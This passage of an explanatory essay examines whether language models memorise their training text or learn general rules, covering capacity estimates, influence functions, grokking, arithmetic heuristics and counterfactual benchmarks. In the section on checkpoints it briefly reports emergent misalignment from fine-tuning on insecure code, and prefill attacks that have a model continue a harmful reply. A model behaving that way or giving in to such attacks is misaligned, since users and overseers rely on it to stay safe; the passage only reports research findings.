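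On that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60,000 gigabytes of plain text at roughly four characters per token. The model could store about one bit, enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question, for every 520 tokens it read.

The capacity figure is uncertain. The models in this experiment had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the result to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400, and better training might store more per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, based on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for models trained on random labels, though capacity there also grew roughly in proportion to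 the number of parameters. The conclusion holds whichever estimate is right, because 8 billion weights at 16 bits each can hold at most 16 gigabytes of information, which is only one bit for every 117 tokens of training text.

The weights therefore cannot contain a full copy of the training text, but they have ample room for selected texts. At 11 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up about 0.14 megabytes, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold some 26,000 novels if the model stored nothing else. Ordinary prose would take less space because it is more predictable than random tokens. Storage limits therefore do not rule out a model that has memorised several thousand well-known works.

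### Is a model a blurry JPEG?

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text. It stores a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. This is the model's cross-entropy loss on the token, measured in bits, so a model that gets better at predicting a text also gets better at compressing it.

Arithmetic coding is lossless, so anyone who has both the model and the compressed file can recover every word. A chatbot has the weights but no compressed file for each document, and Chiang's analogy is about what the weights retain on their own. The analogy is right about quantity, since the weights must lose nearly all the detail.

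The comparison with a compressed photograph is less accurate about which detail is lost. A heavily compressed photograph is blurred more or less all over, but a language model can keep one text almost perfectly and lose most others. Llama 3.1 returned *Harry Potter* nearly verbatim, but Cooper and colleagues could extract little of most other books. Much of this difference is probably due to how often a text appears in the corpus, since Barmina and colleagues found that the passages models reproduced usually occurred there many times.

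The analogy also leaves out that a model can save space by storing a procedure instead of its results, which compressed photographs hardly do. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of $2^{100}$, which a model that can multiply doesn't have to store. A table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while the procedure for addition takes a few lines and also covers numbers that aren't in the table. A model that learns the procedure has compressed its examples and can also answer new questions. The fact that a model compresses its training text therefore doesn't show that it cannot go beyond that text.

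Facts are harder to compress than patterns. For example, nobody can calculate the year a library opened from the years other libraries opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about one trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

### Tracing answers to documents

A search for long copied passages cannot detect lookup when the answer is short. "Mount Everest" occurs in countless documents, and finding it there does not reveal which of them, if any, made the model give that answer. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and check whether the answer changed, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a document $d$ and an answer whose log-probability is $f$, the estimated influence is

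$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(d),$$

where $L(d)$ is the loss on the document and $H$ describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. Roughly, the formula works out how training on $d$ shifts the weights, and then how much that shift raises or lowers the probability of the answer.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each response. For the smaller model, they found the correct answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical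 ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

The influential documents for the mathematical questions contained methods instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics that showed how to calculate a slope. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. In most cases, each factual question depended largely on its own set of documents.

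Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the 5 million documents to check whether the answers to the mathematical questions were missing. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained answers to individual steps but had not ranked among the most influential. They also tested their method for ranking influence on a fine-tuning dataset, where retraining was practical. Removing the documents that the method ranked as influential reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

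The evidence is good but indirect. Five million documents are a small sample of a pretraining corpus, and the real sources of an answer may be outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely that a model would depend on very rare documents for such simple calculations. They also chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the results describe routine calculations, and models may handle harder problems differently.

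In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) found a similar division between facts and skills by counting phrases. They paired phrases in a question with related phrases in its correct answer, and counted how often both occurred in the same document of the Pile. They then divided this count by the number of times the question's phrase occurred. The results form a looser kind of lookup table, in which the two phrases need not be adjacent. The researchers checked whether Pythia models gave higher probabilities to answers with higher values in this table.

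On TriviaQA they did, with a rank correlation above 0.35 in the strongest setting (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order). Counts of exact word sequences gave a correlation below 0.25. The correlation was weaker for the knowledge subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As the models grew, their translations improved and contained more phrase pairs that occur in no document of the Pile, which is hard to reconcile with lookup. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, too few to show how successful reasoning works. Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, also found large differences between tasks when they tested code models with slightly altered prompts.

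Besides measuring correlations, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the instructions to make their wording more or less like the training text. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters answered 36.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with the familiar wording and 29.8% with the unfamiliar wording. This suggests that recall of a fact depends partly on cues in the prompt, as one would expect if the model has stored the fact in connection with particular kinds of text.

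A model need not store a fact as a sentence. In Ruis and colleagues' rankings, the answer to a factual question often appeared in a document in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. The larger model correctly answered a question about the year the Beinecke Library opened. Unless it guessed, it must have learned the year from some document, and in that sense the lookup theory is nearly right about rare facts. But it need not have stored the year in an English sentence. To work out how old the library was in 2000, the model would also need to subtract, and documents about the library don't help with the subtraction.

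## Can next-word training teach general rules?

Training a model to predict the next token doesn't rule out its learning general rules. A model working out a library's age, for example, might have to predict what follows "2000 − 1963 =", and one reliable way to do that is to subtract. Many people nonetheless conclude that a language model can only imitate surface patterns, because pretraining scores only its next-token predictions. To find out what training produces, researchers have had to examine trained networks, and they have found that different networks solve similar problems in very different ways.

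### The argument from form and meaning

The best-known sceptical argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a language model's training data contain only the forms. People use language to convey something to somebody, whereas a model has no such intention and no representation of its reader. If its output seems meaningful, the reader has supplied the meaning. Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model stitches together forms from its training data using statistics about how they combine, without reference to meaning.

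Even if Bender and colleagues are right about meaning, it doesn't follow that the model will get new problems wrong. A pocket calculator intends nothing and has no concept of number, but it adds correctly because its circuits follow a rule for manipulating digits. In many other tasks, such as sorting a list or applying a letter cipher, the right output also depends only on the form of the input. Bender and colleagues' view of meaning gives no reason to expect poor performance on these tasks, so good performance isn't evidence against it.

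They also describe the network as "stitching together observed forms" and claim that no model of the world lies behind its text. Both are claims about what happens inside the network, so the contents of the training data cannot settle them. A long list of correct sums contains only forms, but a learner with the right tendencies could still work out addition from it.

### What the objective leaves open

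The training loss determines the ideal prediction only for contexts that the training data cover. Suppose a corpus contains many correct sums, none involving a number above 999. A rule that adds any two numbers would have the same training loss as one that adds them only if both are below 1,000 and otherwise answers 7. Further training on the same sums would not separate the two rules.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, connect this problem with the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that if any function could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average. A method can do well on some functions only by doing worse on others. Its inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to arrive at from limited data.

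A language model's inductive bias depends partly on its architecture, because a transformer can carry out some procedures more easily than others. It also depends on the optimisation method, which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Capacity matters too, because a model with limited storage is more likely to learn a procedure than a long table of answers.

It would be convenient if a preference for compact rules always led to the right rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, examine an idealised learner that picks the rule with the shortest description among all those that fit its training data. Suppose the true rule $f^*$ takes $|f^*|$ bits to write down and the learner sees $n$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

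$$\frac{|f^*|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, this comes to 0.7%. The learner may have found a different rule from the true one, but that rule will rarely be wrong on inputs like those it was chosen to fit.

The idealised learner, which looks for the shortest rule that fits its training data, can fail completely on other inputs. Yang and colleagues consider calculations that a model writes out step by step in one long text. If the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, a model can succeed by copying it. Copying is a shorter rule than calculating, so the idealised learner prefers it, even though the learner could have expressed the correct rule. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model can be perfect on complete worked solutions and still fail when it has to solve one of the steps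 alone. Real training does not search for the shortest rule in exactly this way, but the proof shows why a bias towards simplicity does not in general prevent shortcuts.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, asked whether language models "simply parrot their training corpora" and answered with a bound of a similar type. For a trained model $h$,

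$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the model's average loss on $m$ training documents, and $R(h)$ is its expected loss on new documents from the same source. $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss on a document. $P(h)$ is the probability the researchers assign to the model before seeing the data, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound false.

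Compression comes in through $P(h)$. Lotfi and colleagues give higher prior probabilities to models with shorter descriptions. If $C(h)$ bits are enough to store the model, then

$$\log\frac{1}{P(h)} \le C(h)\log 2 + 2\log C(h),$$

so a smaller file gives a tighter bound. Take 8 million documents and measure loss as the share of tokens that the model gets wrong, so that $\Delta = 1$. A model that fits into a million bits can do at most about 21 percentage points worse on new documents than on the training documents. For a model with 124 million parameters stored at 16 bits each, the same calculation gives about 930 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the score of random guessing.

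Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained compressed versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers and computing the weights from them. They also mixed a small share of random guessing into each prediction, because the ordinary loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives the correct token approaches zero. For the version with 124 million parameters, they could guarantee that the model's first choice of token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. They could also guarantee that the correct token is missing from the model's top 100 choices at most 58.34% of the time, compared with 99.80% for random guessing.

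The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on held-out documents was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size. The method gave no useful guarantee for the ordinary model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) later obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters by treating tokens instead of whole documents as the data points.

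Lotfi and colleagues also found that their guaranteed loss fell slightly with size, from 12.12 bits at 124 million parameters to 12.01 at 849 million. They argue that this disproves the claim that larger models are simply better at regurgitation. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the bound on first-choice errors did not improve (96.41% and 96.51%) and the comparison covers only compressed models.

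A more basic problem is that a model could pass this test by learning only which words tend to follow which. A table of these tendencies is small, and it predicts new documents from the same source better than chance. Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the words of every training sequence, which destroyed the grammar. The bounds became worse, and the one for first-choice errors became vacuous, but the other two were still better than random guessing. A non-vacuous bound therefore shows that the model has done more than store its training documents, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned anything like a general rule.

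The bound also requires independently drawn documents. Gan and colleagues object that web text does not fit this assumption well because its sources are mixed and its quality is uneven. Lotfi and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that independence depends on how the documents are drawn, not on how similar they are. The bound then holds, but only for further draws from the same collection, so it does not cover a user's question that differs from anything in that collection.

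### A learned rule: modular addition

The clearest evidence that training can produce a general rule comes from a network small enough to analyse in detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 positions, so the answer was the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 113. The network received $a$, $b$ and an equals sign and had to predict the next token.

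Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible problems and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training problem correctly but failed on most of the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen problems climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The network had found a method that no schoolchild would use. It represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The first part of the network turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The middle part combines them with identities from school trigonometry. If $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, one of these identities gives the cosine of $w_k(a+b)$:

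$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v.$$

The last part gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The correct answer gets the highest score because it makes every angle zero or a whole number of turns, where a cosine is largest.

One frequency would not be enough in practice. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. But at frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, because the angle is almost half a turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong answer scores only 1.4.

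Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening in the network. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from its output, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. When they removed the directions in the network that carry those frequencies, its loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. A formula that only described the network's behaviour from outside would not have predicted both results.

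The method also let the researchers see when the network learned the rule. During training they repeatedly removed the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on problems from its training set. For the first 1,400 passes the removal made little difference, so the network was relying on memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes the removal did more and more damage, because the network was building the rule alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen problems hardly moved during this period. It jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the network lost most of the memorised part, so judging by accuracy alone would date the learning of the rule thousands of passes too late.

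Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, pushed the network from memorised answers to the trigonometric rule. Both solutions fit the training problems almost perfectly, but the rule needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched to the rule. With more training data, the delay disappeared and the network improved on seen and unseen problems at the same time. Both results support the view that when different rules fit the training data about equally well, other parts of the training process determine which one the network learns.

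Similar solutions appear in related networks. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model trained on pictures of modular arithmetic problems also uses periodic features and trigonometric identities. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

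Modular multiplication at first seemed to lack a comparably tidy rule, because researchers looked for a few frequencies in the network's weights and found all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong mathematical tool. On a clock with 7 positions, every number except zero is a power of 3. For example, $3^2$ gives 2 and $3^3$ gives 6, so multiplying 2 by 6 amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, and $3^5$ gives the correct answer, 5. When the analysis treated numbers as exponents, the apparently messy weights showed a few clear frequencies, because the network had turned multiplication into addition. Researchers who find no rule in a network may therefore have looked for it in the wrong form.

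Nanda and colleagues' network memorised first and generalised later, but that order is not universal either. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence had one word from every category, with five categories in a fixed order and the sixth at the beginning or the end. A model that had learned only this grammar would need $\log_2(2 \times 10^6) = 20.9$ bits to encode a sentence. A model that needs fewer bits for its training sentences must have memorised something about them.

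Early in training, the loss on familiar and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits, so the models generalised from the start. As training continued for up to a million steps, the larger models' loss fell below that figure on familiar sentences and rose on unseen ones. The smallest model's loss stayed close to it on both. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the account by Morris and colleagues, in which models start to generalise once memorisation has filled their capacity. The results probably differ from those for modular addition because the grammar shows up in simple counts of which words follow which, whereas no such count helps with adding numbers on a clock. Neither generalising first nor memorising first is a general law of how language models learn.

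### Many partial rules

A general-purpose language model has to learn far more than one operation on 113 numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia and GPT-J) do arithmetic. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", and in Llama 3 every number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. The researchers replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity recorded on another problem and measured the effect on the answer. They found a subset of components that accounted for 96% of the smaller Llama 3 model's performance on these prompts.

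In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation. A neuron here is one number that the layer computes on the way to its output. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the tokens in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning rules that each narrow down the answer without determining it.

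A made-up case shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Given "226 − 68", one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those of answers ending in 8, and a third those of answers from 155 to 165. Only 158 is raised by all three. The network can reach this answer even if no neuron does the subtraction and it has never seen the problem before.

The researchers tested this by disabling all the neurons for one rule at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which that rule applied, and by less on other problems. The fall was only partial, as one would expect if several rules contribute to each answer. For individual problems, disabling neurons from the relevant rules did much more damage than disabling the same number from irrelevant ones. The model's wrong answers had a related cause, since those problems involved at least as many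 applicable neurons as the others, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

There was also no sign of grokking in saved copies of Pythia. The final set of rules built up gradually between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. Disabling 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the model probably did not start with a different method and replace it later.

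This finding counts against both lookup and the idea that a model that adds correctly must have learned the school method. But the distinction between heuristics and an algorithm is less sharp than the names suggest. Each frequency in the modular-addition network is also a weak clue, and the network must combine five to get the answer. The difference is that one formula generates all five and they apply to every input, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' rules have gaps, and some are not triggered by problems they should cover.

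There are other reasons for caution. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic themselves, by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and the history of modular multiplication shows that a regular procedure can look irregular to an analyst. They mention earlier work that found trigonometric features in pretrained models fine-tuned on addition, and regard those features as one part of a larger mechanism. They also note that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently. The models had to answer immediately, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model writes out column addition digit by digit, which uses its weights in another way.

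### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model can make near-perfect predictions without finding the law behind its data. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the coordinates from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Vafa and colleagues compare the model to Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits from their geometry long before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity.

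To find out whether the model had gone further than Kepler, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and on five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical as physics. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave predictions from which the program recovered Newton's law every time.

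The test may be too strict in one respect. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit but does affect the force on it, so the coordinates probably contained little information about the mass, which the model needed. The comparison model received the mass directly. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the coordinates.

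A second experiment hints at what the models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on records of the board game Othello, and the networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one kind to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. On other new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves.

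This fits the training objective closely. Two boards with the same legal moves call for much the same prediction at that point in the game, so telling them apart does little to reduce the loss on the next move. The boards may allow different moves later, so a perfect predictor would still have to track every piece, but a network can be right most of the time while tracking less.

Neither experiment involved a language model trained on general text, and architecture makes a difference. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers did worse than the other designs they tried on a simpler task, tracking a position on a line. They also cite work in which a network with a purpose-built structure recovered the law of gravity from orbits. The orbit model shows only that a model can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law.

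### Switching between copying and generalising

If a network can contain both a shallow pattern and a general rule, the finished model's behaviour depends on which one dominates. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this during the pretraining of full-size language models. It used OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion, because their developers published the training data and many intermediate copies of the models, known as checkpoints. All the models were trained on at least nine times as much text as a widely used rule of thumb recommends for their size, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the results.

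Six tests used prompts alone. In each, a shallow pattern suggests one answer and the task requires another.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Reviews with swapped labels, so that praise counts as "negative", then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive answer | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that does not | 83 | 16 |
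| Successive answer | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy answer | Obvious truths and falsehoods with correct labels, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost 110 cents and the bat costs 100 cents more; the price of the ball | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Multi-hop persona | About 100 separate facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about, say, the figure's doctor | None fixed in advance | The doctor's name |

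The most dramatic swing was on the sums with successive answers. The larger OLMo 3 model answered 81% correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Those 40 billion or so tokens were less than 2% of its training text up to that point. Wen and colleagues call this "mode-hopping" and found it in all six tests, in both families of models. In the persona test, for example, from 2 trillion tokens onwards the larger OLMo 3 model could name Adolf Hitler from the listed facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

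Two more tests involved fine-tuning. To measure out-of-context reasoning, the researchers trained checkpoints on facts about an unnamed city or computer function, then asked the resulting models to identify it. Success rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next. The second test measured emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure computer code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

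Wen and colleagues considered whether the swings were an artefact of measurement. Noisy measurements should also make scores on ordinary tests fluctuate, but scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout. Most of the tests compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so a failure to follow the expected format cannot explain the swings there. Scoring each answer as either right or wrong cannot explain them either, because the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers swung in the same way.

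They also tested whether the swings came from the weights fluctuating from step to step, as they often do in training. They trained a checkpoint for one more step, with various batches of text and even a very high learning rate, and its answers barely changed. This rules out fluctuation between single steps, but not drift over the many steps between two checkpoints. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints, a standard remedy for fluctuations, reduced the swings but did not remove them.

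A checkpoint that does badly on one dataset often does well on another, so the evidence does not support reading "mode-hopping" as the whole model switching between two states. The correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews with flipped labels, and near zero between sentiment and topic datasets. It was high only between paraphrases of the same dataset. Larger models were more consistent, but even they seem to switch separately for each kind of problem.

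A model that scores zero may still know how to subtract. After the answers 1, 2, 3, the number 4 is a reasonable continuation, so the prompt fits two rules, and the test measures which one the model follows. If the two answers have nearly equal scores inside the network, a modest shift in those scores can reverse the outcome on most of the problems at once. That would explain how ordinary mathematics results can stay level while this one collapses. It also makes the result less alarming as a finding about ability, but no less important for predicting what the model will do.

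The choice of checkpoint affected results after further training. Wen and colleagues compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well on their tests, with one at 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After the same post-training in mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the first also resisted more attacks in which somebody writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue (53% against 21%). The better checkpoint had been trained on less text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models steadily move from copying to understanding as training continues.

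Model size helps up to a point. The smaller OLMo 3 model scored close to 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining, while the larger one often got it right but sometimes went back to failing. On harder problems the larger models behaved like the smaller ones. Larger models also use more computation per token, and when Wen and colleagues compared models that had used the same total computation, the larger ones had no advantage.

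Their conjectured explanation is that the general and shallow mechanisms compete for a limited number of weights, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which grows stronger. In a preliminary experiment on the successive-answer sums, they continued training one checkpoint on text similar to text that had favoured either the pattern or the correct answer in the original run. Each selection made the model favour the intended response more steadily, while with randomly chosen text it kept switching between the two. This supports the part of the explanation about training text, at least for one test and one checkpoint.

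It does not test the part about limited capacity, and the comparison at equal computation does not clearly support that part. Wen and colleagues also checked whether checkpoints that generalise well have simpler internal representations, as a preference for compact rules might suggest. Only some did, and the measures of simplicity predicted performance little better than a random baseline. A direct test would need to vary the number of weights while keeping the text and its order fixed, and trace whether a shallow mechanism takes over weights from a general one when the answers change.

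## How well do models handle problems unlike their training text?

One popular view is that language models only interpolate, meaning they fill the gaps between examples they have read and fail on anything outside them. Another is that they reason much as a person would. Changing one rule in a familiar problem helps to distinguish between these views. A person who understands the problem should be able to apply the new rule, perhaps slowly, but a system that depends on familiar examples should do badly or keep following the old rule.

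### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built variants of this kind for 11 tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, and a 1 in the second column from the right stands for nine. To add 35 and 48, a person works out that 5 + 8 is one nine and four left over, writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 84, whereas base 10 gives 83. The method is the same in both bases, but people write far more sums in base 10.

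When it worked step by step, GPT-4, the best of the four models in the study, got 98.2% of the base-10 sums right but only 38.6% of the base-9 sums. Confusion about the notation cannot explain much of this drop, because the model correctly named the number after a given base-9 number 90% of the time. It also did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than similarity to base 10.

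Other tasks showed the same pattern. Python numbers the items in a list from 0. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume a version that numbers them from 1, its accuracy at working out what a program does fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. Its accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

Neither view explains these results well. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right, which a system confined to base 10 could not do. But somebody who understands carrying should not need 16 examples to apply it in another base. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could manage the altered tasks if they had enough time. They also found that the better GPT-4 did on the ordinary version of a task, the better it tended to do on the altered one, and they conclude that a model can reason and recite at once.

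The size of the gap is uncertain in both directions. Sums in base 9 may be harder, since they have slightly more digits on average. But the web probably contains some base-9 arithmetic, so a completely new rule might have caused a larger gap.

GPT-4 is an old model, but a more recent test of the same kind produced an even wider gap. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five frontier models 80 programming problems. The top models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but scores in five obscure languages, including Brainfuck and Whitespace, were between 0 and 11%.

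Brainfuck can compute anything Python can, but programming in it is harder. Its eight commands do little more than move along a row of numbers and raise or lower one of them by 1. Most professional programmers would also fail at first. The models' failure is strong evidence against the idea that a model good at programming can program in any language, but weaker evidence that models work differently from people.

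### School problems with irrelevant details

Word problems allow smaller changes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. If a model had memorised the published problems, it should do worse on the new versions.

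Most of the models did worse, usually by a few percentage points. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters fell from 87% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. These falls are weak evidence of memorisation, because a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. All the models were also tested on the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to be slightly easy, nearly every model would appear to decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the score on the originals as exact. They concede that the differences are not significant under the test their critics prefer.

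Irrelevant details had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On problems like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77.4%. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing models eight worked solutions to the same problem without the irrelevant detail helped some a good deal but made little difference to others.

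Mirzadeh and colleagues think that the models convert phrases into operations because their training problems contained only relevant information. This is plausible, but people might make the same mistake. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, and a pupil who had learned to expect that might also subtract the small kiwis. The test also doesn't show whether the model is misled by the meaning of the clause or only by the extra number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) therefore adds a control that puts the same number into a clause with no bearing on the calculation, such as a descriptive remark. If the control causes fewer errors, the difference must come from how the model interprets the distracting clause.

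Newer models cope with most superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, altered in seven ways at increasing strengths. The stronger models mostly coped with changes in format and wording. Their performance collapsed on questions they should have declined to answer, especially those with impossible premises. An impossible premise would be taking 15 eggs out of a box of 12. Almost every school problem has an answer, so this may be the same kind of failure as with the kiwis, in which a model relies on a pattern from school problems where it doesn't hold.

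Letting a model use a computer doesn't necessarily help it with unfamiliar problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model that wrote a program for each problem and left the arithmetic to the computer coped worst when the names and numbers in the problems were changed. The model could already do the arithmetic reliably in words, and if its program misrepresented the problem, the computer still ran it as written.

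Frontier models still struggle with open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six of them, and even the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences follow more stable mechanisms. But open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so the scores probably depend partly on which consequences the assessors expected.

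### A toy transformer outside its training distribution

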